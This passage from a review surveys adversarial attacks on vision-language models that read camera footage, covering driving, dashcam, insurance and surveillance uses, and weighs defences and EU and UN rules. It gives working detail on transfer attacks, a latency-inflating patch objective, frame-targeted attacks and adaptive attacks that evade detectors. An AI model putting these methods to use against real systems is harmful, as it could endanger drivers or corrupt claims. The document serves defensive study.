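The attacker had full access to the encoder, so the low figures in the last column show how much the attack's success depends on a close match between the two sides of the "≈" in the formula. A rough match can leave the model with a picture that resembles neither scene.

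Zini and colleagues argue that an attack made on one open model would threaten every system with the same encoder, such as the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. But their figures come from attacking each model through its own encoder. The encoders of the two Qwen versions may also have different parameters despite their shared design, because Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained all parts of the model together, according to *Semantic Router*.

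In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues analyse how such drift affects an attack. They compare the best direction for changing the pixels on the public encoder with the best direction on the finished system. If developers keep the encoder frozen and add a new final part, the two directions differ only because of that part. If they retrain the encoder, every changed block can add to the difference. Lu and colleagues designed their attack on open video encoders to reduce this difference. They report that it works on systems built from those encoders across 24 video tasks, without knowledge of the task or its training data.

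The light triangles test VLMs more directly. Zhao and colleagues optimised them on CLIP alone, then showed the pictures to VLMs grouped under the same encoder. LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24%, and OpenFlamingo's from 45% to 3%. A bright triangle over an object might confuse any model, so a comparison with VLMs that use unrelated encoders would show how much of the drop is due to sharing an encoder.

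### Which closed models have researchers tested?

The closed models in these attack studies are mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Besides the attack on the three OpenAI models above, researchers tested CAD on GPT-4o, CAVALRY-V on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and *ADVEDM* on three commercial models. Some attacks caused barely noticeable losses, while others succeeded in most cases.

None of these studies attacked a closed model released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may resist transferred attacks better, or their encoders may resemble those of open models as closely as before. Companies rarely publish enough about their encoders for outsiders to tell which.

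The driving models in these tests, such as Dolphins and LeapVAD, are open research systems, so the results don't show how a commercial car's software would react.

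## What decisions could go wrong when the description is false?

A false description is most dangerous when software acts on it before a person or another sensor checks the scene. In a car with radar, a description that leaves out a truck may change little, because the radar still detects the truck. In an insurance claim, the same description could shift the blame for a crash if nobody watches the video.

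### Where software reads camera footage today

Two developers of self-driving technology give VLMs an advisory role. One of them, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness on their own, so its VLM only gives "hints" to the driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser) data for fast reactions, and a VLM that uses camera images to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The system diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows that the VLM outputs embeddings as well as text, so an attack could influence the car without producing a false sentence that an engineer could find later.

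Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, also keeps safety-critical control separate from its vision-language model. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the model can make the car drive more conservatively, avoid overtaking or yield more readily, but it doesn't issue steering or braking commands. Nvidia's Alpamayo models have a more direct role in driving. *Nvidia launches Alpmayo family to accelerate safe, reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (James, 2026) describes them as vision-language-action models that bring step-by-step reasoning to driving decisions.

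Companies that run fleets of trucks and vans use dashcam software to judge their drivers. LightMetrics (2026) sells a filter, built on vision-language models, that re-examines every alert from the camera and removes those it classifies as false before a manager sees them. For drowsiness alerts, the company reports that the filter raised precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, from 94% to 99.1%. It doesn't report how many genuine alerts the filter removes, which precision doesn't measure. If the filter leaves 1,000 genuine alerts and 9 false ones, precision is 99.1%. If it removes another 100 genuine alerts and one more false one, precision is still 99.1%. An attacker who wanted to hide a drowsy driver would try to make the filter remove a genuine alert, because the manager would never learn of it.

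Other fleet products act on the driver directly. Geotab's coaches drivers without requiring a manager to review each alert (Geotab, 2026). Samsara's "AI-powered ride-alongs" observe drivers at intervals and assess them on 22 factors (Alexander, 2026, *Samsara's new safety innovations help fleets see, understand, and act on risk*). The feature also writes a summary for the manager and assigns training to the driver (CCJ, *Samsara introduces new AI capabilities*). An earlier Samsara product uses AI to distinguish harsh driving from necessary manoeuvres (Gibson, 2025, *Smarter safety starts here*). If such a system missed a pedestrian the driver had braked for, a good decision could go on the driver's record as a fault. Geotab and Samsara do not say whether their AI is a VLM, so attacks on VLMs may not work on their products.

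A false description can lead to unfair coaching even without an attacker. In *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction*, Sakajo, Takato and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to describe ten-second dashcam clips and then advise the driver. In one clip, the driver rolled through an intersection on an icy road at 8 mph. The smaller model described the road as dry. The larger one identified the ice but added that the driver was "using aggressive language", which the reference description doesn't mention, and then advised the driver to stay calm and avoid such language. Both models gave the speed as 10 mph, although they had received no speed data.

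These two descriptions scored 0.91 and 0.92 on BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference in meaning. Without this training, the same models scored 0.84 and 0.83 for vaguer descriptions of a snowy street that contained neither error. A company choosing between them by these scores would have picked a model that invented details.

Crash and insurance software also increasingly works from video. InsureVision's VisionScore confirms crashes and estimates their severity from dashcam footage instead of motion sensors, which can miss slow collisions. FinTech Global's *InsureVision’s VisionScore™ goes live on 150k cameras* (2026) reports its launch. Fleet Auto News' *Fleet dashcams move from recording crashes to predicting risk* quotes a promise that insurers will have the footage and a severity estimate within five minutes of impact.

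Netradyne, another dashcam company, automates the paperwork. According to Mostashari (2026), in *Netradyne Intelligence, Expanded*, its software agent gathers the video, the first notice of loss, the trip timeline and the driver's history into one record and sends it to the people concerned. The record also includes a crash reconstruction, according to Netradyne (2026). It is not clear from these accounts whether InsureVision or Netradyne uses a VLM for this work.

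NYU Tandon's *New AI Language-Vision Models Transform Traffic Video Analysis to Improve Road Safety* presents a research system that analyses accidents in video from fixed traffic cameras. In some uses, the text is stored and searched later. Johnsson and Müntzing (2026), in *Captioning Engine for AD/ADAS Data using Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, studied VLM captions for sorting large amounts of driving footage and finding rare scenes. A false caption has no immediate effect in this use, but engineers who search the captions may never find the scene, and a driving model may then be trained without it.

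| Use | What the output does | Examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Influences the car's actions | Waymo, Mobileye | VLM |
| Filtering driver alerts | Removes alerts automatically | LightMetrics | VLM |
| Coaching drivers | Triggers coaching or training, informs managers | Geotab, Samsara | AI, type not specified |
| Crash records and claims | Goes automatically to people who then decide | InsureVision, Netradyne | AI, type not specified |
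| Traffic-camera analysis | Informs people | NYU Tandon | VLM |
| Sorting driving footage | Stays in storage until someone searches it | Johnsson and Müntzing | VLM |

### A missing truck in a car with radar

Suppose a car designed like Waymo's receives the false description from *ADVEDM*'s test as a hint. The description includes a green light and a clear lane but leaves out the truck ahead.

The car's fast system has separate evidence from radar, which detects an object ahead and measures its distance, so the planner should slow down regardless of the hint. If the planner gave the hint too much weight and accelerated, an emergency brake that relies on radar could still stop the car. Either way, the car can avoid a crash without anyone correcting the description, which may stay in the log as if it were accurate.

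The outcome could be different if the description were wrong about the traffic light, because radar can't measure the colour of a light. The emergency brake would react only once another vehicle crossed the car's path, when there might be too little time to stop. The fast system's own camera software might recognise the red light, but an attacker who alters the feed before it splits would change the images for both parts of the system.

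A false report of a hazard is also hard to rule out. If the VLM reports a burning vehicle, a clear radar path doesn't prove that the road is safe. Developers add a VLM to handle scenes that the other sensors can't interpret, so those sensors provide the least evidence against a false description in the same scenes. A false report would more likely cause a needless stop than a collision, though a sudden stop in fast traffic is also dangerous.

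The damage a false hint can do also depends on what the planner lets it change. In all of TechTime's examples for Mobileye, the hint makes the car more careful. If the model can only add caution, a false "the lane is clear" removes a warning but can't override the radar or shorten the following distance. If the model helps choose the car's path, the car relies more on its remaining safety systems when the description is false.

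### The same missing truck in an insurance claim

Now suppose the vehicle is a delivery van without radar and it has hit the truck from behind. Someone alters the dashcam file, and the insurer's software describes a green light and a clear lane shortly before impact. An adjuster who relies on this description might conclude that the truck had suddenly pulled into the lane, and blame the truck driver.

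A motion sensor in the van would confirm a hard impact and its time, but not where the truck was five seconds earlier. A crash reconstruction might reveal the error if it used the truck's own data, but could repeat it if it used the van's altered video. In that case, the claims file would contain a description, a notice of loss and a reconstruction that agree because they all trace back to the altered video.

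A person watching the video would see the truck, because the changes are too faint to hide it from people. Motive's *AI Accuracy* describes a team of more than 400 people who review possible collisions after the software does. But their task is to remove false alarms and make sure no collision goes unnoticed, and in this case the collision was real. They would catch the error in the written description only if they also compared it with the video.

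Independent footage is a stronger check. Verisk's *Claims Video Capture* offers insurers traffic-signal data and video from several sources. Footage from another car or a street camera could show the truck waiting in the lane. The signal data wouldn't help here, because the model described the light correctly, but they would expose an attack that made the model describe a red light as green.

Claims staff have days to make these checks, not seconds like the car, but an adjuster has to decide to make them, whereas the car's radar works on every trip. Claims staff are also under pressure to work quickly. Mostashari cites an analysis by the insurer Travelers in which lawyers became involved in 39% of claims reported within nine days and 73% of those reported after more than 25 days. Disputed crashes may take longer to report, so the figures don't prove that faster reporting keeps lawyers out.

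Automatic uploads make this fraud harder. If the camera sends the video within seconds of the crash, the attacker needs access to the camera's software and, as with any live feed, a perturbation prepared in advance.

### Five decisions in a row

Whether an attack achieves its aim can depend on several decisions in a row. Take a success rate of 66% per decision, the border's result against Qwen2.5-VL with five targets, purely as an illustration. If five decisions were independent, the probabilities would be

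all five go the attacker's way: 0.66⁵ ≈ 12.5%

at least one does: 1 − 0.34⁵ ≈ 99.5%

The number of successes an attacker needs depends on the aim. Directing a car along a chosen route of five turns requires five. Causing a crash or triggering a false alarm may require only one. If a system raises an alarm when any of five pictures shows a burglar, the attacker must succeed on all five to hide the burglar.

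Neighbouring pictures from one camera share the same street, lighting and border, so they are not independent. A car waiting at a light may record almost the same picture five times, and if a bright reflection makes the attack fail on the first, it will probably fail on the second as well. Li and colleagues' results on driving and robot videos varied widely from one video to another, which is consistent with this.

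Suppose the attack works on 90% of pictures in 60% of drives and on 30% of pictures in the rest, and that the five decisions within each drive are independent. The average success rate is still 66%.

| Relation between the five decisions | All five succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 99.5% |
| Easier and harder drives | 35.5% | 93.3% |
| All five always have the same result | 66% | 66% |

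In every row, the attacker succeeds on an average of 3.3 of the five decisions. When successes cluster in certain drives, the attacker more often succeeds on all five decisions and also more often fails on all five. The figures that assume independence therefore understate the risk of a long deception and overstate the chance of at least one false answer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* provides some evidence on longer sequences. In its simulated crosswalk runs, patches made for one model still pushed other models towards the unsafe answer in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. The study concludes that this leaves too little reliable information for a car to recover between errors. These averages can't establish that, because they don't show whether the correct answers came in a useful stretch or were scattered. The study's significance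 tests do account for correlation between frames of the same run, as tests on such data should.

In a moving car, a false answer can also take the car off the route the attacker trained the border for, or cause a collision that ends the sequence.

### When the answer comes too late

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, made models take longer to answer. They asked yes-or-no questions about driving, such as whether the driver needs to take over, which a model normally answers in a few tokens. When they added a crafted square at a fixed position in every frame, usually near a corner, the model produced hundreds of tokens. Language models generate tokens one at a time, so the answer took much longer.

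The attack is white-box and universal. The attacker trains the square on a collection of videos by minimising

L = L_TF + λ_ban · L_ban + λ_stop · L_stop

L_TF falls as the model becomes more likely to write a long, repetitive text chosen by the attacker. L_ban is the combined probability that the answer begins with "Yes" or "No" or ends immediately. L_stop penalises an early end:

L_stop = average over the first K tokens of −log(1 − pₖ)

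Here pₖ is the probability that the model ends its answer at token k. The penalty for that token is about 2.3 when the probability is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. The two weights λ set how much these penalties count.

Tang and colleagues measured the average answer times on two collections of driving videos, BDD-X and D²-City, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer:

| Model | BDD-X, clean | BDD-X, attacked | D²-City, clean | D²-City, attacked |
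|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 1.12 s | 9.38 s | 0.70 s | 4.90 s |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 0.16 s | 15.57 s | 0.73 s | 10.66 s |
| Video-LLaVA | 0.38 s | 11.47 s | 0.38 s | 6.64 s |

The paper describes the largest increase as more than 15-fold, but Qwen3-VL's answer time rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, which is about 15 seconds longer and 97 times as long. The exact delay is uncertain because other tests of Qwen3-VL on BDD-X, apparently with the same kind of square, produced averages of 173 and 487 tokens, compared with 395 in the main test. Any of these lengths would still delay the answer by several seconds.

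The square replaces the pixels beneath it and is plainly visible. When it was limited to faint changes, Qwen3-VL gave its usual two-token answer. A square trained on BDD-X also worked on D²-City, where LLaVA-NeXT-Video produced 487 tokens on average, but on general videos the model produced only 63. An attacker therefore needs footage similar to the target's, as well as the model's parameters.

A late answer can be as harmful as a false one because a warning is useful only while the driver can still react. Tang and colleagues use 2.72 seconds as the time a driver needs to regain control, so if a car is six seconds from an obstacle, the model has 3.28 seconds to answer. Every average response time in the table meets that deadline on clean inputs and misses it under attack. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 216 metres in the 15.57 seconds that Qwen3-VL needs under attack, so a "yes, take over"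 would come too late to give the driver any more warning than a "no".

Delays can also accumulate. In their simulation of a continuous video stream, the model has to finish one answer before it starts the next:

total delay = time for this answer + max( 0, previous total delay − time between questions )

If a system receives one question per second and takes 15.57 seconds to answer each, the first answer arrives 15.57 seconds after its question, the second 30.14 and the third 44.71. Discarding old questions would avoid this backlog, but even the first answer would miss the six-second deadline. The delay matters less in a car that uses the VLM for hints, because the radar and brakes work without its answers. It also hardly matters in an insurance claim. It could matter in a surveillance centre where one computer serves many cameras in turn, since a single attacked feed could delay alerts from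 the others.

### Recognising a real attack

The delays above come from stored videos and a simulated stream. The other attack results come from stored footage, simulators and vehicles that researchers operated. The insurance fraud and delayed surveillance alerts are possible harms, inferred from how such systems work.

A real attack might be hard to recognise because models also make mistakes on ordinary video. In Sakajo and colleagues' test, the model made a false claim about aggressive language from ordinary video, and the same claim would look suspicious if it had appeared after someone tampered with the file. A company that finds a truck missing from a description would probably blame the model, and compression might already have removed the faint changes that would reveal an attack. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

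## Which defences help, and what must makers test?

Signing a camera's video exposes any change made between the camera and the computer, and masking the edge of the picture removes an adversarial border, but each leaves other attacks untouched. Defences that detect or correct altered pictures aim to cover more attacks, but the evidence for them is weaker. Few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows how they work. Such a test is called adaptive. If a detector gives each picture a suspicion score D, for example, the attacker can include it in the search:

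minimise L( f(x + δ, p), t ) + μ · D(x + δ)

The weight μ sets how much the attacker cares about escaping detection. A defence that works only when this second term is missing will fail once the attacker learns about the defence.

### At the camera: signed video

A camera with a secret key can compute a digital signature for each video frame from the frame's pixels, number and time. The receiving computer checks the signature before using the frame. The check fails if someone has changed even one colour value by one level, so it exposes changes too faint for a person to see. Including the frame number and time also prevents an attacker from replaying old footage. An attacker who knows the method still can't forge a signature without the key.

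A signature proves that the pixels came from the camera, but not that the scene was genuine. The camera will sign a picture of a crafted billboard or a beam of coloured light as it would any other picture. It will also sign altered pixels if malicious software inside the camera changes them before signing. An attacker could instead play a manipulated video on a screen and film it with a signing camera. Faint changes probably wouldn't survive refilming, but a coarse border might.

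In the insurance example, a signature would show that someone had altered the dashcam file, even if the van's driver owned the camera, as long as the driver couldn't extract the signing key. Software that accepts videos from any phone or camera can't rely on signatures, because many files will arrive unsigned.

### At the input: masking and re-encoding

Let m be 0 for the pixels that a mask covers and 1 for the rest. If the attacker has changed only covered pixels, then

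m · (x + δ) = m · x

If the mask covers the whole adversarial border, the model receives exactly the same picture with or without the attack, however the attacker made the border. For the 6-pixel border on a 300 by 300 picture, the mask hides about 8% of the view. The software has to apply the mask before shrinking the picture, because shrinking mixes border pixels with their neighbours.

An attacker who can change the edge of a digital picture can usually change any part of it, which weakens defences that crop or mask the edge. Li and colleagues' largest corner patches reach 40 pixels into the picture, and cropping that much from every side would leave only 54% of it. Masking just the corners would hide 7%, but the attacker could then move the patches again.

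Re-encoding a picture, for example as a JPEG, should remove changes of one or two levels but does little against stronger noise. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested JPEG compression on the driving model Dolphins with pictures altered by CAD, the attack built around a false driving story. Compression lowered the model's score from 45.0 to 43.2 on clean pictures and from 40.9 to 39.3 on the most strongly altered ones, so it removed useful detail without repairing the damage.

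Large, smooth patterns survive compression too. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues tested a traffic-sign classifier on signs with crafted shadows. JPEG compression lowered its accuracy from 56% to 44%. Random cropping lowered accuracy by 25 points on shadowed signs and 22 on clean ones.

An attacker can also prepare for these defences by applying them during the search and keeping only the changes that still work. According to *VALD* (2026), which proposes a multi-stage attack detector, M-Attack resists common defences because its search already includes cropping.

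### At the input: varying the sampled frames

An attack on a few chosen video frames fails if the model never receives them. TokRA's attacker altered the 10 frames, out of 150, that Qwen3-VL would sample. If the software sampled 10 frames at random instead, it would pick fewer than one altered frame on average, and none about half the time. The attacker would then have to alter the whole clip without knowing which frames the model would process together. Random sampling doesn't help against an attack that already covers every frame, such as a fixed border.

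Choosing frames by their content can create a new weakness. Some software picks the frames that best match the user's question. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes PoisonVID, an attack that makes harmful frames seem less relevant to the question, so the software skips them.

### Cleaning the picture doesn't recover missed events

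Zhu and colleagues tested whether defences built for altered pictures also help when a model misses ordinary footage of violence, crime or pornography. Their test framework, DeftEval, combined eleven defences with five video models, five ways of hiding the footage and the three types of content. They tested each of the 825 combinations on 100 videos that the model had failed to flag without a defence.

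The defences restored very little detection. When the attack was designed to keep harmful frames out of the sample, the models flagged an average of 4.9% of the videos with a defence in place. When harmful footage was present in every frame, as a small inset or a see-through layer, they flagged only 3.0%. The choice of defence explained 3% of the variation in the results, compared with 25% for the choice of model.

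Even these small gains may not come from the defences. The test used only videos that the model had missed, so almost any alteration to the pixels might change a few borderline answers to "yes". Slight random changes to the pixels would have been a useful control. The study also didn't measure how often the defences caused false alarms on harmless videos.

The failure makes sense because these defences remove noise, and the hidden footage isn't noise. They also work only on frames the software has already selected, so they can't restore the ones it skipped. VideoPure, a defence made for video, estimates movement by comparing neighbouring frames, but the sampled frames may be seconds apart. It recovered 3.4%, slightly less than the average for the ten image defences.

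Changing the model's own processing helped more. When Zhu and colleagues turned off or reduced the merging and discarding of visual tokens, the recovery rate with two of the defences rose from 4.8% to 11.0% for the inset and see-through attacks. This supports Cao and colleagues' suspicion that token merging causes some omissions. But the models still missed 89% of the videos, and keeping more tokens means each video takes more computation to process.

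### At the model: NutVLM

NutVLM, published in February 2026, adds a detector and two kinds of correction to an existing driving model. The detector divides a picture into blocks, tries to reconstruct each one and measures the errors. Large errors suggest an attack, and their distribution suggests which kind. Errors concentrated in one area point to a patch, while errors spread over the whole picture point to noise. The program combines these clues in

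C = C_local · (1 − H)^0.8

C_local is the share of the total error that falls in the largest connected area of high error. The entropy, H, is near 1 when the error is spread evenly. With invented values of 0.5 for C_local and 0.9 for H, C is about 0.08, above the 0.02 threshold for a patch. With invented values of 0.1 for C_local and 0.98 for H, C is about 0.004, so the picture would count as noisy if its errors were large enough.

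NutVLM covers a suspected patch with grey. For noise, it changes the question instead of the picture. It uses CLIP to check whether the picture and the question match, and if they match poorly, it searches for extra words that improve the match. In the paper's example, these include "remncar" and "thisvideo", followed by exclamation marks. The correction has an obvious weakness because it matches the question to the altered picture. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to make CAD's pictures, so the added words could pull the model towards the false content.

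Peng and colleagues tested NutVLM on Dolphins using the set of altered videos that Wang and colleagues published. The overall score averages six tasks, one of which is describing the scene in detail.

| Strength of the attack | Overall, no defence | Overall, NutVLM | Description, no defence | Description, NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 45.03 | 46.83 | 38.96 | 38.61 |
| 1 | 45.52 | 45.71 | 38.24 | 35.19 |
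| 2 | 43.58 | 44.97 | 39.12 | 34.27 |
| 3 | 43.56 | 44.59 | 36.50 | 32.89 |
| 4 | 40.86 | 41.74 | 36.44 | 28.96 |

NutVLM raised the overall score more on clean videos than at any strength of attack, so some of the gain probably does not come from removing an attack. Description scores fell at every level, by more than 7 points under the strongest attack. This evidence gives a company that uses a VLM to describe footage little reason to adopt NutVLM.

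Even the overall gain at level 4 is doubtful. The paper prints an average of 40.86 for the model without the defence, but the six task scores average 41.98, which would put the undefended model slightly ahead. The abstract's "4.89% improvement" appears to be the sum of two average gains from different tests, 1.06 points against noise and 3.83 against patches.

The results for patches on traffic signs are more convincing. Covering the patch raised the average grade for the model's answers from 52.5 to 56.3, with no loss on clean pictures. Speed remains a problem because the system processed only 0.44 frames per second, and it was hardly faster without the correction step.

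Peng and colleagues call CAD an adaptive attack in the sense that it is tailored to driving. CAD's altered videos were made before NutVLM, and the paper describes no attack that tries to evade the detector or exploit the correction.

### At the model: are vehicle-trained VLMs harder to fool?

Developers can also train a model on altered pictures. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, notes that this takes a lot of computation and may not protect against other attacks. Such training can also lower accuracy on clean pictures. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' tests, it raised one sign classifier's accuracy on shadowed signs from 56% to 69% but lowered its accuracy on clean signs from about 95% to 74%.

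They propose using VLMs instead, without any training on attacks. They trained six VLMs on three vehicle tasks, called the results Vehicle Vision-Language Models (V2LMs), and compared these with classic networks under three known attacks: shadows on traffic signs, a crafted patch of dirty road, and camouflage on cars. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with a separate VLM trained for each task.

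| Task and attack | Classic networks | Six VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, shadow | 39 and 73 | 9 to 16 |
| Steering direction, dirty road | 40 | 0.3 to 14 |
| Finding cars, camouflage | 35 | 0.1 to 7 |

The abstract gives the VLMs' average loss as under 8%, but the detailed results average about 8.5 points, which is still far less than the classic networks lost.

All three attacks come from earlier research on classic networks, and the paper describes no version optimised against a VLM. The results therefore show that these patterns transfer poorly to VLMs, which helps against an attacker who doesn't know that a car uses one. They don't support the title's claim that VLMs are "inherently" robust. The patches that Wang and colleagues designed for driving VLMs did mislead Dolphins, despite its training on driving.

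The VLMs also needed training on the vehicle tasks to be useful. Before training, they recognised 1% to 31% of the traffic signs. After training, they differed most in speed. On a data-centre processor, LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per picture and the newer NVILA took 80. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for vehicles, but a car's computer is much less powerful than the processor they used.

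They suggest running a VLM alongside the car's existing vision software. An attacker would then have to fool two different models with the same picture, which is harder than fooling one, but their tests didn't include an attacker who tried to fool both.

### At the output: many questions about one picture

An attack that makes a model mistake a ship for a cat may not make the picture resemble a cat in every other respect. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use this to detect altered pictures. Their system uses CLIP-type models to measure how well a picture matches 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects, rather than asking for written answers. It also checks whether related prompts get similar scores and whether the scores change when the picture is slightly blurred or shifted.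 A small network then classifies the whole pattern as normal or abnormal.

The study gives one of the clearest examples of what an adaptive test can reveal. The figures are AUROC values for three types of attack on small photographs from CIFAR-10, and random guessing would give 50%. The two tests also differed slightly in other ways.

| Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
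|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| CW, which searches for a very small change | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| Flow, which bends the picture | 99.9% | 76.9% |

The detector went from nearly perfect to moderately useful, but it still did better in the adaptive test than four other detectors, which averaged 66% to 69%. It takes about 29 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre processor.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle for continuous video. In a test with a non-adaptive attack, the detector caught 93% of altered pictures while also flagging 5% of clean ones. At that rate, a camera that sends one picture per second would cause 180 false alarms per hour. Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test the detector on driving or surveillance footage.

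*PDA* (2026) describes a way to correct the model's answer instead of only raising an alarm. The method runs the model on a question in different wordings and combines the answers according to how well they agree. Under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, this raised accuracy from 25% to 57% on one set of pictures and from 45% to 75% on another. Attacks designed to counter the rewording lowered accuracy only to 53–55% on the first set and 70–74% on the second.

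This is the best result against adaptive attacks among the defences here, but the attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. The attack that combined both methods of preparation did less damage on the second set than either method alone, when a thorough search should have done at least as much.

### At the output: other frames and other sensors

Software can also compare answers across video frames. If a model reports that a traffic light is red, then green for half a second, then red again, at least one answer is probably wrong. If the model errs on 10% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But a fixed border can cause the same error in all five frames, which makes the majority vote wrong too. An attacker who knows about the check only has to make the false answers consistent.

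Other sensors can also expose a false description, as radar would with the missing truck. After Bin Jahlan and colleagues' attack, Dolphins no longer mentioned that the car between the snow banks had stopped. A speed sensor could have shown whether it had. Such checks cover only what the sensor measures, and they need a rule for when the sensor and the description disagree, such as slowing down or sending the video to a person.

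### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate their outputs. Where appropriate, makers must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording covers adversarial borders and altered frames, but the article doesn't specify a test or an acceptable attack success rate.

Whether a camera system counts as high-risk depends on its use. The Act's list includes remote biometric identification, some police uses and safety components in road traffic management. A shop's system that only describes what its cameras record isn't automatically on the list. A dashcam that evaluates employed drivers probably is, because the list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Software for motor insurance claims isn't, because the insurance entry covers only pricing and risk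 assessment for life and health insurance.

Article 2 exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from the direct application of Article 15. Vehicle law governs these systems instead, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

UN Regulation 155 already requires vehicle manufacturers to assess cyber risks, protect vehicles against them and test the protection before approval. Its list of threats includes false messages sent to the vehicle, and the matching protection is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial pictures, but a manufacturer would have to consider tampering with a built-in camera's data in its risk assessment. The regulation less clearly covers a billboard crafted to mislead the model, because the attacker doesn't break into the vehicle.

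| System | Article 15 of the EU AI Act | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera built into a new car | Not directly | Yes; in the EU, for new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| Add-on dashcam that evaluates employees | Probably, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Add-on dashcam for private use | Usually not | No |
| Surveillance system | Only for listed uses, from 2 December 2027 | No |

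The AI Act's duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to the date in the table.

Neither law states how much the attacker in a test should know, though this can greatly affect the result. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector reaches an AUROC of 99% against ready-made attacks but only about 79% against attacks designed to evade it, so a maker who ran only the easier test could report the higher figure. The test should also use the product's real compression and frame sampling, since a defence that works on separate, uncompressed images may fail on the video the model receives.
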